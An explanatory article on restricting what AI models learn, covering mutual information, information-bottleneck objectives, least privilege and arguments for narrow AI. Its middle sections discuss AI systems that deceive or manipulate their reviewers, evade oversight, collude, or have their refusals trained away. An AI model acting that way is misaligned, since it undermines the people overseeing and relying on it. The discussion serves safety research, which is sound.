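# Limiting what an AI model learns to what its task needs

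## What it means for a model to learn only what it needs

Under a proposed safety principle for artificial intelligence, a model should learn only the information and abilities its task requires. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. If the principle were followed, a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions would not also reveal who the patient is, and a customer-service model would be unable to explain how to culture a pathogen. The principle draws on a computer security rule about access, the limits that data protection law places on personal data, and the part of information theory that deals with compression.

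By contrast, developers train large language models on text about nearly everything. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) points out that every user then gets the same model, with identical internals, whatever their task. Narrowing such a model requires deciding what to narrow, because "what the model has learned" can refer to several measurable things.

### Objectives, weights and representations

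A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start at random values. The training objective is a formula that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. Gradient descent calculates small changes to the weights that would reduce this error on a batch of examples, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine how the model responds to every input.

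The most important objective for language models is next-token prediction. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that did come next by minimising cross-entropy loss, as *Information Capacity* (2025) sets out. In bits, the loss on one token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is one bit if that probability was a half, and ten bits if it was 1 in 1,024. This formula is the same whatever the text is about. A model predicts a chemistry textbook better if it has learned some chemistry, and a court judgment better if it has learned some law, so "what the task needs" covers almost anything people have written about.

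A representation is the internal state, a long list of numbers, that a model computes from one input on the way to its answer. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) distinguishes it from the weights, which are all that the model retains of past data. The representation describes the current input, which the model may never have processed before. In a spam filter, the weights summarise last year's mail and the representation describes a message that arrived this morning. By convention, X stands for the input, Z for the representation and Y for the right answer to the task.

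### Measuring information in bits

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells an observer about another. Its definition starts from entropy, H(X), which is the uncertainty about X before anyone has looked: one bit for a fair coin flip, two for a pair of independent flips. Suppose an observer then sees Z. The uncertainty that remains is H(X|Z), and mutual information is the total minus the leftover, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, explain it:

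I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

It is zero when the two variables are independent, and it comes out the same in both directions.

Take an input that consists of two fair coin flips, A and B, and a task that consists of reporting A. A representation that keeps both flips leaves nothing uncertain, so it holds 2 bits about the input, and it holds 1 bit about the task because it settles A. A representation that keeps only A leaves B unknown. It holds 1 bit about the input and still 1 bit about the task. It does the job equally well, and the bit it lacks, the one about B, is what the principle would have a model drop. Other choices are possible:

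| What the representation keeps | Bits about the input, I(X;Z) | Bits about the task, I(Y;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A, but wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| Whether A and B match | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that real networks can depart from the ideal second row by discarding something the prediction needs or keeping something it does not. In the row about matching flips, an observer who sees only whether the flips match learns nothing about A, but an observer who already knows B learns A outright. Zero bits about a variable therefore means that someone with no other relevant knowledge learns nothing about it.

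The table also depends entirely on the choice of Y. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) builds a theory on this dependence, using a second variable to define what is relevant in the first. In its example of recorded speech, the speaker's tone of voice is unnecessary for transcription, while most of the words are unnecessary for identifying the speaker. The paper derives an objective, called the information bottleneck, that rewards a representation for the information it holds about Y and penalizes it for all the information it holds about X.

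*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to language models, where Y is the text that follows. It describes training as lossy compression, like that of an MP3 file, which omits frequencies most people cannot hear. In OLMo2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, the representations first gained information about the coming text and then slowly lost information about the input, ending near the theoretical limit. Smaller models compressed poorly late in training. Ordinary training thus seems to discard some of what its objective does not need, at least in larger models. But the objective here is to predict text from a broad crawl of the web, and a model that keeps close to the minimum for that objective can still hold far more than any single user's job requires.

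### Three quantities that move separately

A developer who wants a model to learn less could try to lower any of these:

- Information about an input in the representation, I(X;Z). This is what someone who intercepts the internal state could work out about the message or photograph behind it.
- Information about the training data in the weights, which Achille and colleagues write as I(w;D), with w for the weights and D for the dataset. It measures how strongly the outcome of training depends on which data went in, so it belongs to the whole training procedure and not to one finished file.
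- Capability, meaning what the model can do when someone tries seriously to get it to, including by training it further.

Capability differs from everyday behaviour. A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Rauba and colleagues observe that the relevant computations remain in the weights after safety training and output filtering, and that some prompts can still activate them. Capability is also a matter of degree. With enough data and computing power, anyone can train a network from scratch to do what other networks do, so the practical question is how much effort it takes to bring out an ability.

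An untrained language model's representation of a prompt can hold all the information in the prompt, even though the model's weights hold none about any dataset. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It proves that, under mild assumptions, two different prompts lead to different internal states with probability one over the random starting weights, and that gradient descent preserves this property. I(X;Z) is therefore at its maximum, H(X), even before training, when the model cannot write a sentence. In billions of comparisons across six existing models, no two prompts produced the same state.

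The same researchers built an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt from the states at all its positions. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first one, keeps the one whose state matches the given state, then moves on to the second token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that recovery has exactly one correct answer, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

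This theorem is compatible with the compression that Conklin and colleagues measured, because the two results distinguish states at different resolutions. Nikolaou and colleagues count any difference between two states, however small. Conklin's group sorts states softly by direction and mostly measures what they reveal about single tokens, so its estimate misses very fine distinctions. An input can be exactly recoverable in principle and still score low on a coarser measure, so a claim that a model "discards" its input means little without a stated resolution.

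Restricting a model to a very small output does not keep training data out of its weights either. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, trained a network on 500 small photographs to classify each as animal or vehicle, an answer that carries at most one bit about any picture. They then reconstructed many of the photographs from the weights alone. Their method uses a theorem that, over a long training run, the weights approach a weighted sum of terms, each from one training example near the boundary between the classes. They searched for images that would satisfy this equation. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, extended the method to classifiers with more classes and reported preliminary success with 5,000 training images. These results are good evidence that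 a model's weights can hold more information about its training data than its output carries, but weak evidence about how much could be recovered from a large model, because the networks were simple and the training sets small.

A model's weights can also be full of training data without giving it any useful ability. Morris and colleagues trained language models on strings of independent random symbols, which have no pattern to learn. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. One with 6.86 million weights stored roughly 25 million bits about its training data, which only enabled it to predict those particular strings.

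In the reverse case, a model retains little about any one example and is still useful. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion weights, trained with differential privacy. This method caps how far any single example, here a stretch of 1,024 tokens, can change the weights, and adds random noise to each update. The team took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without the method had reproduced some text. VaultGemma was considerably less capable than a comparable ordinary model, scoring 52 per cent against 71 on ARC-E, a test of easy science questions. That put it about level with the slightly larger GPT-2 from some years before. It probably remained useful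 because the method limits the influence of each stretch of text separately, so the model can still learn a fact that thousands of documents repeat while retaining almost nothing of a phone number that occurs once.

A model may be one training step away from a capability even when its output holds no information about the input and its weights hold none about the task's data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer is X itself, and the model multiplies X by a single weight *a*, which the developer has set to 0 without using any data from the task. The output is always 0, so it holds no information about the input, and the weight holds none about the task's data. If someone then trains the model further on the error ½(*a*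 − 1)², the slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and every answer is correct. The input already contained the answer in usable form, and only one number had to change. The example shows that zero information does not in general imply that a capability is absent, though it is too small to show how quickly a real language model would recover a missing ability.

### Where the principle comes from

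The security rule dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for large computers shared by many people. One of them, least privilege, is that programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the paper's airline example, reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, but cannot print the full passenger list. The rule's main purpose is to limit the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule. They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute laws, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

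Data protection law takes a similar position, out of concern for the people the data describe. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 ties the use of personal data to a stated purpose (purpose limitation) and restricts the data to what that purpose needs (data minimisation).

Neither rule carries over to AI models unchanged. An airline can withhold a passenger list from a clerk by locking the file, but a trained network has no separate file for each thing it has learned. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a privilege, and their definitions differ. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) define it as the ability to infer a particular attribute of a person from the representation of their data, which makes least privilege a limit on what that representation reveals. They explicitly connect this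 definition to purpose limitation. Rauba and colleagues define privilege as the internal computation available to a model while it answers. Their method keeps the full model intact and restricts how much of it can run for each request.

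## The safety argument for models that know less

Under least privilege, a clerk who cannot open the passenger list cannot leak it, out of malice or by mistake. The safety case for limiting what a model learns applies the same reasoning to knowledge:

1. Causing a particular harm takes certain knowledge or skill.
2. The model lacks that knowledge or skill.
3. The model cannot regain it, and nobody else can readily supply it.
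4. The model therefore cannot cause the harm or help anyone else cause it, whatever its aims or its user's.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that "tasks that require absent information cannot be performed". Information that never enters a system, in training or in use, cannot appear in its internal state or its answers. The system also cannot pass that information to another system, however the two communicate. Drexler holds that this applies to any hardware, algorithm or level of intelligence.

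A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge to answer them, so its developer has to make the refusals hold for every prompt anyone might try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites a competition that found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. It adds that developers have made such attacks much more laborious, so refusals are worth having. But anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and train the refusals away. Doing so does not expose harmful knowledge if the model never learned it.

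That advantage lasts only as long as the knowledge stays missing. The model may infer what its developer left out from what remains, find it with a search tool, or read it in a document that a user pastes into the prompt. Someone with the weights may also train the model further. Drexler's version limits inputs during use as well as training, so it does not apply to a model with an open connection to the web. He argues that inference has limits, since nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contains no language. The gap in that example is much wider than the gap for a model that has learned undergraduate microbiology but has seen no paper on one particular pathogen. Few gaps are permanent, so the strength of the protection depends on how much effort it takes to close them.

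Even if a harm requires certain knowledge, that knowledge does not have to be in the model. A user who already knows the dangerous step may want help only with the ordinary steps around it. The Singapore Consensus notes that people can split some harmful tasks into subtasks that each look harmless, and that some laboratory protocols are useful for both legitimate and harmful experiments.

### Keeping out knowledge of people

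The most ambitious versions of the argument come from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task. Developers would withhold knowledge of minds from such a system, because deceiving someone requires some idea of what that person will believe.

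Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is one such proposal. A genie, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terminology, is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the alignment wiki Arbital, describes one that models minds only in ways its designers have approved in advance. The name alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talk of inner mental life. According to the article, the restriction might reduce the danger that the system deceives or manipulates its programmers, improves itself repeatedly, reasons about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, or commits "mindcrime" (mistreating a simulated person detailed enough to be sentient). The genie could still understand materials and machines well enough to do something of great importance.

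Building such a system would be hard. The designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human or anything that humans have partly shaped. If they approved each new subject by hand, they could not keep up with a system that started one every second. A system that keeps learning might also try to learn what it lacks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* therefore lists as a separate problem "epistemic exclusion", which means building an AI that never learns a chosen fact and never wants to.

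Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that AI safety researchers should put more effort into systems that do not model human preferences or thinking. Their main concern is that modelling humans makes human judgement a worse test of the AI's work. In their example, an AGI designs a transit system for a new city, and people review the plans before construction. A system that knows about transport but not about people can produce a plan that looks good mainly by producing a good plan. A system that can predict what reviewers will approve of can also succeed by finding a poor plan that appeals to them. The mutual information between the system's output and the reviewers' judgement is then higher, so the review is a less independent check.

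Suppose a system proposes 100 plans, of which 20 are good, and reviewers accept every good one. If they also accept 8 of the 80 bad plans, 20 of the 28 accepted plans are good, or about 71 per cent. If the system has learned to make bad plans appealing and reviewers accept 40 of them, only 20 of the 60 accepted plans are good, or a third, even though the system is just as good at engineering as before.

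A system without human models can still end up producing plans that fool its reviewers. When reviewers reject a plan, engineers adjust the system and try again, and many rounds of adjustment can favour such plans. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only between one version and the next.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer flips a sign in the objective, a system built to solve puzzles may avoid solving them, while a system built to satisfy human preferences may act against those preferences. They also think an accurate model of people is most of what a system needs to manipulate them, so a small error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. They do not present any of these arguments as decisive.

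*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger thinks the best possible STEM AIs would likely have goals that put them at odds with humans, but hopes this would be easier to prevent in a system that has no model of humans. He also notes that a model that considers only scientific problems could still create another model that considers the rest of the world. Developers would therefore also have to stop the first model from pursuing goals internally, or keep any such goals very short-term.

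Another drawback of STEM AI is that it could not help researchers align other AI systems with what people want, because its safety would come from not modelling people. Hubinger raises this problem for no other proposal on his list. The technology that STEM AI produced could even make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer.

### Bounded knowledge and bounded tasks

Drexler proposes many AI services instead of a single general agent. Each service would perform a bounded task, and some would build new services. Developers would control each system's size, the information it receives, what it remembers and what it practises. Drexler also expects strong pressure to work efficiently to eliminate abilities that a task does not use, because they take up capacity and computing time. For instance, he expects a translation system to have no ability to guide vehicles.

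Developers have since built general-purpose models instead. The models that people now use for translation also write software, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. This is consistent with Drexler's point about efficiency, because a model trained to predict text about everything has almost no off-task abilities to lose. But it means that efficiency makes a model safer only where someone has chosen a narrow objective.

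Drexler thinks a system can have broad knowledge and still be safe. A translation system, for example, needs to know about sport, technical subjects and human motives to translate well, but he considers this knowledge harmless because training keeps the system to turning one piece of text into another. He would also train models on vast collections of writing to predict which actions people approve of, and use them to check other systems' plans.

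Drexler treats a predictor of human approval as a safety component, but Kumar and Garrabrant give such a predictor as an example of a human model, which they consider a source of danger. Drexler would keep the predictor apart from systems that have goals, so that engineers can test it on its own. This partly answers the concern about manipulation. But if another system searches for plans that score well with the predictor, it may find plans that only look good, which is the same problem as with the transit reviewers.

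### Arguments for narrow AI in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent case for narrow AI is that it is easier to control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building AI that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. He recommends "Tool AI", which may have one or two of these properties. One example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that is extremely capable but narrow and easy to control. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, contends that such tools would bring most of the benefits people want from AI. Nuclear physics, for instance, already has physicists, and they need better tools. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, but he replies that people can wait until general AI is safe and still enjoy its rewards, whereas rushing could end in catastrophe. He made the case again in May 2026 on the Future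 of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

The Singapore Consensus organises research around the same three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but neither general nor autonomous, while a robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor expert. Researchers can limit autonomy by restricting what a system can affect, and intelligence by using a weaker model for an easy job. Only the work on limiting generality, such as removing knowledge of biological hazards, limits what a model knows about a subject.

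Other advocates have different reasons. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends narrow tools where they are available because their bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs make them easier for agencies to check. It accepts that many cases will lack the data or money for a viable narrow tool. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) favours specialisation because it is useful. It recommends that a model first acquire generic knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which it learns by predicting parts of its training data. A specialist built that way could know as much as a generalist, so the paper gives the argument from absence little support.

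*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes removing an AI's goals but not its knowledge. Its "Scientist AI" would learn how the world works and answer questions about it, but would not act on motives of its own. Some other safeguard would then have to protect against malicious users.

### Misuse and autonomous harm

Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, from malfunctions, which include loss of control over the AI. Limiting a model's knowledge helps much more against malicious use, because that danger usually comes from knowledge of a particular subject. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers can identify the relevant virology papers and protocols and leave them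 out of the training data. The Singapore Consensus cites evidence that this makes the knowledge considerably harder to restore.

For loss of control, the Singapore Consensus lists a different set of abilities: planning and acting autonomously, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research. Developers could exclude the technical literature on cyberattacks and AI research, though this would seriously weaken a model meant for programmers. Planning and persuasion are harder to exclude because they appear in many kinds of writing. Recipes, project schedules and outlines of proofs are all plans, and people persuade one another in novels, advertisements, court speeches and letters of complaint. Filtering out all persuasion would leave little human writing. Developers also train models directly on long tasks, which rewards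 planning regardless of what the original text contained.

STEM AI deals with persuasion by excluding almost everything people have written about people from the training data. The model would still learn to plan, because engineering problems require it. A less drastic option is to withhold particular facts about a system's situation, such as how its developer monitors it. Drexler observes that systems working on separate problems would naturally receive only the information relevant to their own problem, and argues that this makes it harder for them to collude in deceiving people. Facts about a system's situation are easier to define than persuasion, but a system that can browse the web or read its developer's files may find them.

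Protecting against either misuse or deception by the model can leave the other danger unchanged or make it worse. A model that knows no virology may be just as able to deceive its developers. A model that knows a great deal about chemistry but nothing about people might be unable to deceive anyone, yet still be very useful to someone who wants to make a poison.

### Objections and replies

A system that knows little about people may follow their instructions without giving them what they wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without modelling people. Designers could restrict the system to problems with an objective test of success, such as proving theorems, but someone would then have to turn human needs into problems of that kind, and even a superb theorem prover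 does not obviously lead to a better future. Close human oversight also makes it harder to keep a system ignorant of people, because it learns about them when they rate how it reasons as well as what it produces. These are weak objections to leaving out a hazardous subject, because a customer-service model can understand its customers without knowing how to culture a pathogen.

Knowledge of people is also hard to exclude because so many other subjects contain it. A transit problem involves passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. Ordinary language models learn about people from the start, since people wrote most of their training text, much of it about themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models. Such a system would probably not learn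 to manipulate its designers from a few traces of them. This becomes less certain as systems get better at inference, and it no longer holds if a system has a reason to seek more information and the means to get it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, doubted that avoiding models of minds would make AI much easier to control. He argued that if a system is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about bugs partly answers this. Designers do not know which faults remain in a system, and an undiscovered fault may do less damage if the system cannot deceive them.

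Christiano also thought it would be shocking if developers accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" for safety. Developers who built systems without human models would have to compete with developers who included them. Hubinger replies that purely scientific work, such as protein folding, could be worth more than anything other forms of advanced AI produce. Drexler replies that no single service needs every ability. These replies are plausible for scientific tools but much less so for assistants, whose value depends on understanding the people they work for. Competition matters far less when developers exclude only a small amount of knowledge. Almost no customers need instructions for a biological weapon, and the Singapore Consensus suggests that rival developers could share filters for such material, since none of them benefits from training on it.

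## Training objectives that discard what the task does not need

Anyone who filters hazardous material out of training data has to decide in advance what counts as hazardous. A suitable training objective could make that decision unnecessary. The developer would specify only what the model must predict, and training would remove from the representation whatever that prediction doesn't need, including details nobody had thought to exclude. The information bottleneck is the best-known attempt at such an objective.

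### Scoring a representation

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek's method looks for the representation Z that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

The training objective penalizes I(X;Z), the information that the representation Z keeps about the input X, and rewards I(Y;Z), the information it keeps about the right answer Y. The developer chooses β, which sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one bit about the answer.

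In the example of the two coin flips, suppose the task is to report A. The lowest score is best. At β = 2, keeping both flips scores 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, keeping only A scores 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, and keeping nothing scores 0. The objective therefore discards B, although nobody labelled it irrelevant. A higher β does not change this, because keeping B always adds one bit to the score and provides no information about A. If β is below 1, keeping nothing is best, because no representation can hold more bits about the answer than it holds about the input. In this example, β therefore only determines whether A is kept, and the change happens at β = 1. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, note that only one critical value of β matters whenever the input fully determines the label.

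The best representation satisfies a set of equations that tend to give each input a code leading to the same prediction as the input itself. Heads-heads and heads-tails both mean that A is heads, so they end up with the same code. When there are few possible inputs, a computer can start from random codes and apply the equations in turn until the codes settle. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) explains that this is good enough for clustering words, but that mutual information is in general too hard to compute for data such as images.

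### A version that neural networks can use

Alemi and colleagues replaced both terms with bounds that a network can calculate. One training step goes as follows:

1. An encoder network reads an input and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code.
2. The algorithm draws a random code Z from the bell curves that these means and spreads describe.
3. A decoder network predicts the label from Z, and the algorithm calculates the cross-entropy loss on that prediction.
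4. The algorithm adds a penalty, which is β times the divergence between the input's bell curves and a fixed set with mean 0 and spread 1.
5. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to lower the total.

Here β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means more compression, whereas in the original formula it means less. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) lists several such variants.

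The penalty works because the fixed curves, called the prior, are the same for every input, so a code drawn from the prior carries no information about its input. For a single number in the code, the penalty is about 5.5 bits for a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.1, about 1.2 bits for a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, and zero for a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Training therefore encourages the encoder to be precise only where precision improves the prediction.

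The random draw is essential because a network without noise can preserve its whole input in tiny differences between internal states, which is why Nikolaou's group could rebuild prompts exactly. With noise, the codes of similar inputs overlap. When Alemi and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of two numbers, a moderate penalty left the predictions good but made it uncertain where any one image would land among others of the same digit, so an outsider who saw the code would find it hard to tell which image produced it. Unlike earlier methods, this one finds the irrelevant parts of the input automatically, without requiring the user to name the sensitive parts.

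Compression also made the model slightly more accurate. On the digits, an ordinary network misclassified 1.38 per cent of test images, and the best bottleneck model misclassified 1.13 per cent. The error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. At that point the code held less than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, which is too little to distinguish ten digits.

The best models' codes, however, held somewhere between 10 and 100 bits, or 3 to 30 times what it takes to name a digit. This figure is an upper bound, so the real surplus may be smaller. Still, a developer who chose β for accuracy alone would probably have kept more information than the label required.

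### Minimum Necessary Information

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, gives an exact definition of how much a representation should keep. His criterion, called Minimum Necessary Information, is

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z)

I(X;Y) is the amount of information the input X contains about the answer Y. The representation Z should keep all of that information, so I(Y;Z) must be as large as I(X;Y). It should keep nothing else about the input, so I(X;Z) must be no larger than I(X;Y). In the coin example, keeping only A makes all three quantities equal to one bit.

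To reach this point, Fischer minimises

I(X;Z|Y) − γI(Y;Z)

The first term is the surplus, which is the information the representation gives about the input to someone who already knows the answer. It equals I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z), so the objective is the same as the original bottleneck with γ = β − 1. Fischer's preferred setting of γ = 1 corresponds to β = 2. The new form is useful because the surplus has a known target of zero. If the representation keeps both coin flips, the surplus is one bit, so a developer knows there is one bit still to remove.

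The only change to the algorithm is that it replaces the fixed prior with the prediction of another network, which is trained to predict the code from the label alone. It penalises the encoder for departing from that prediction. The encoder can then give a photograph of trousers a code typical of trousers without penalty, and is penalised only for encoding details that distinguish them from other trousers.

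Fischer trained 60 models on small images of ten kinds of clothing. At γ = 1, the estimated information in the code settled at exactly log₂ 10 bits, the amount in the label. The estimate can only be too low, so the code may hold some information beyond that. The models trained at γ = 1 stayed accurate and were harder to fool with images that an attacker had subtly altered. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best of three models at γ = 1 classified 97.51 per cent correctly, compared with 97.06 per cent for the best of three with much weaker compression.

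Fischer also replaced the clothing labels with random ones, so that the images held no information about the labels. Ordinary networks began to memorise the random labels after about 40 passes through the data, while all but the most weakly compressed bottleneck models had learned nothing after 100 passes. This is the best evidence that a penalty on the representation can also limit what goes into the weights, at least when the data contain no pattern.

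These results are attractive because safety measures usually reduce performance, and here a developer who wants accuracy has a reason to compress. They also have some theoretical support. Fischer cites a bound on how far the information measured on training data can differ from the true figure. Each extra bit in the representation doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples.

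Researchers still use the method for narrow tasks. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers that first identify concepts a person can understand, then use them to choose a class. Such classifiers often encode extra information about the image in the concept scores, which makes the explanations misleading. A penalty on I(X;C), where C is the concepts, reduced this leakage. On the CUB dataset, it also raised one model's accuracy from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent. On another dataset, AwA2, accuracy fell for several models, in one case from 83.6 to 82.3 per cent, although the paper describes the gains as consistent.

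### When the answer is uncertain

Fischer's three quantities can be equal only if the representation determines the label with certainty. Suppose the task is still to predict A, but someone flips the label 10 per cent of the time. Knowing A then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the input carries 0.53 bits about it. A representation that keeps A holds 1 bit about the input, nearly twice what the criterion allows.

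The model could blur its record of A until it held only 0.53 bits. That means getting A wrong one time in ten, and these errors add to the errors in the label. The representation then disagrees with the label 18 per cent of the time and holds only 0.32 bits about it:

| What the representation keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Score at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
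| A, but wrong one time in twenty | 0.71 | 0.42 | −0.12 |
| A, but wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other code avoids this. Asoodeh and Calmon give an exact formula for the most information a representation can hold about such a label at each level of compression, and it shows that a representation must keep the full bit about A to capture all 0.53 bits about the label. Fischer acknowledges that the criterion cannot always be met, but points out that common image datasets give each image a single label, so a powerful model can come very close to meeting it.

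Many tasks are more like the noisy coin. A patient's exact age may predict a disease only loosely, yet the best prediction still uses the exact age. "Only what the task needs" could therefore mean everything that improves the prediction, which reveals more about the patient than the answer does, or no more than the answer contains, which makes the predictions worse. At β = 2, the objective produces a compromise by making the representation get A wrong about one time in twenty. Whoever chooses β decides how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

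### Does ordinary training compress by itself?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that networks discard irrelevant information even without a penalty for keeping it, which would mean developers don't need to add one. They trained small networks on inputs of 12 binary digits, which allow 4,096 patterns, with a yes-or-no label. They divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins, counted which patterns fell into which bins, and tracked each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label.

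Training seemed to have two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input and ended close to the bottleneck's theoretical limit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss of information to noise in gradient descent, which estimates each step from a sample of the data. Once the errors are small, the random part of the estimate is larger than the useful part. The weights then drift randomly among settings that solve the task, which, they argued, removes details the task does not use.

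Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed how general the compression phase was. According to *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), they argued that it appeared only in networks with a saturating activation function. An activation function converts the sum of a neuron's inputs into its output, and a saturating one flattens out at the extremes. The networks in the original experiment used tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1.

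The bins can make such a network appear to lose information. If two inputs bring a neuron's sum to 0.5 and 0.6, tanh converts these to about 0.46 and 0.54, which fall in different bins. If training then makes the weights ten times larger, the sums become 5 and 6, and both outputs exceed 0.999 and land in the top bin. The measured information falls even though the two outputs still differ. The popular ReLU function leaves positive sums unchanged, so its outputs have no upper limit near which they would bunch together. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) reports no clear compression phase in networks that use ReLU throughout. It adds that mutual information between continuous quantities is in general ill-defined, so the result depends on how the researcher divides them into bins.

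According to Conklin and colleagues, Goldfeld and colleagues showed that networks do not need to compress to handle new data well. Asoodeh and Calmon regard the claim of a universal compression phase as refuted by both experiment and theory. Some networks may still compress, but a developer cannot assume that ordinary training will discard what a task does not need. Checking whether it has is also difficult. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) still lists estimating mutual information in large representations as a significant practical problem.

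### Compression in language models

Conklin's group studied the same question in language models. Binning every neuron separately would take far too much memory in models that large, so they used a coarser estimate. They reduced each internal state to its direction and compared it with 100 random reference directions. They then divided the state's weight among these directions, giving more to the closer ones. Averaged over many states, these shares show how widely the states spread. The group repeated this for the states at one particular token, such as every occurrence of "bank". If those states spread much less widely than states in general, the representation holds a lot of information about the token.

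The input X is the current token, or a run of up to four tokens ending with it, and Y is an equally long run of the text that follows. The researchers use the same 10,000 passages from a web crawl throughout so that they can compare models and stages of training. They do not claim to measure a model's true entropy.

OLMo2 7B gained information until its loss levelled off, then began to lose it. From then on, information about the current token fell while information about the next one held steady. This slow compression took up most of training. The same pattern appeared in the 32-billion-weight version, on two other collections of text, and when the researchers halved the number of reference directions.

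The version with one billion weights completed the first phase but not the second. It oscillated for much of its training and drifted slowly away from the theoretical limit. Size alone does not explain this. Pythia 1.4B, an older model trained on about 7 per cent as much text as OLMo2 1B, did compress, while the larger Pythia 6.9B was still expanding when its training ended. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of weights to compress data of a given complexity.

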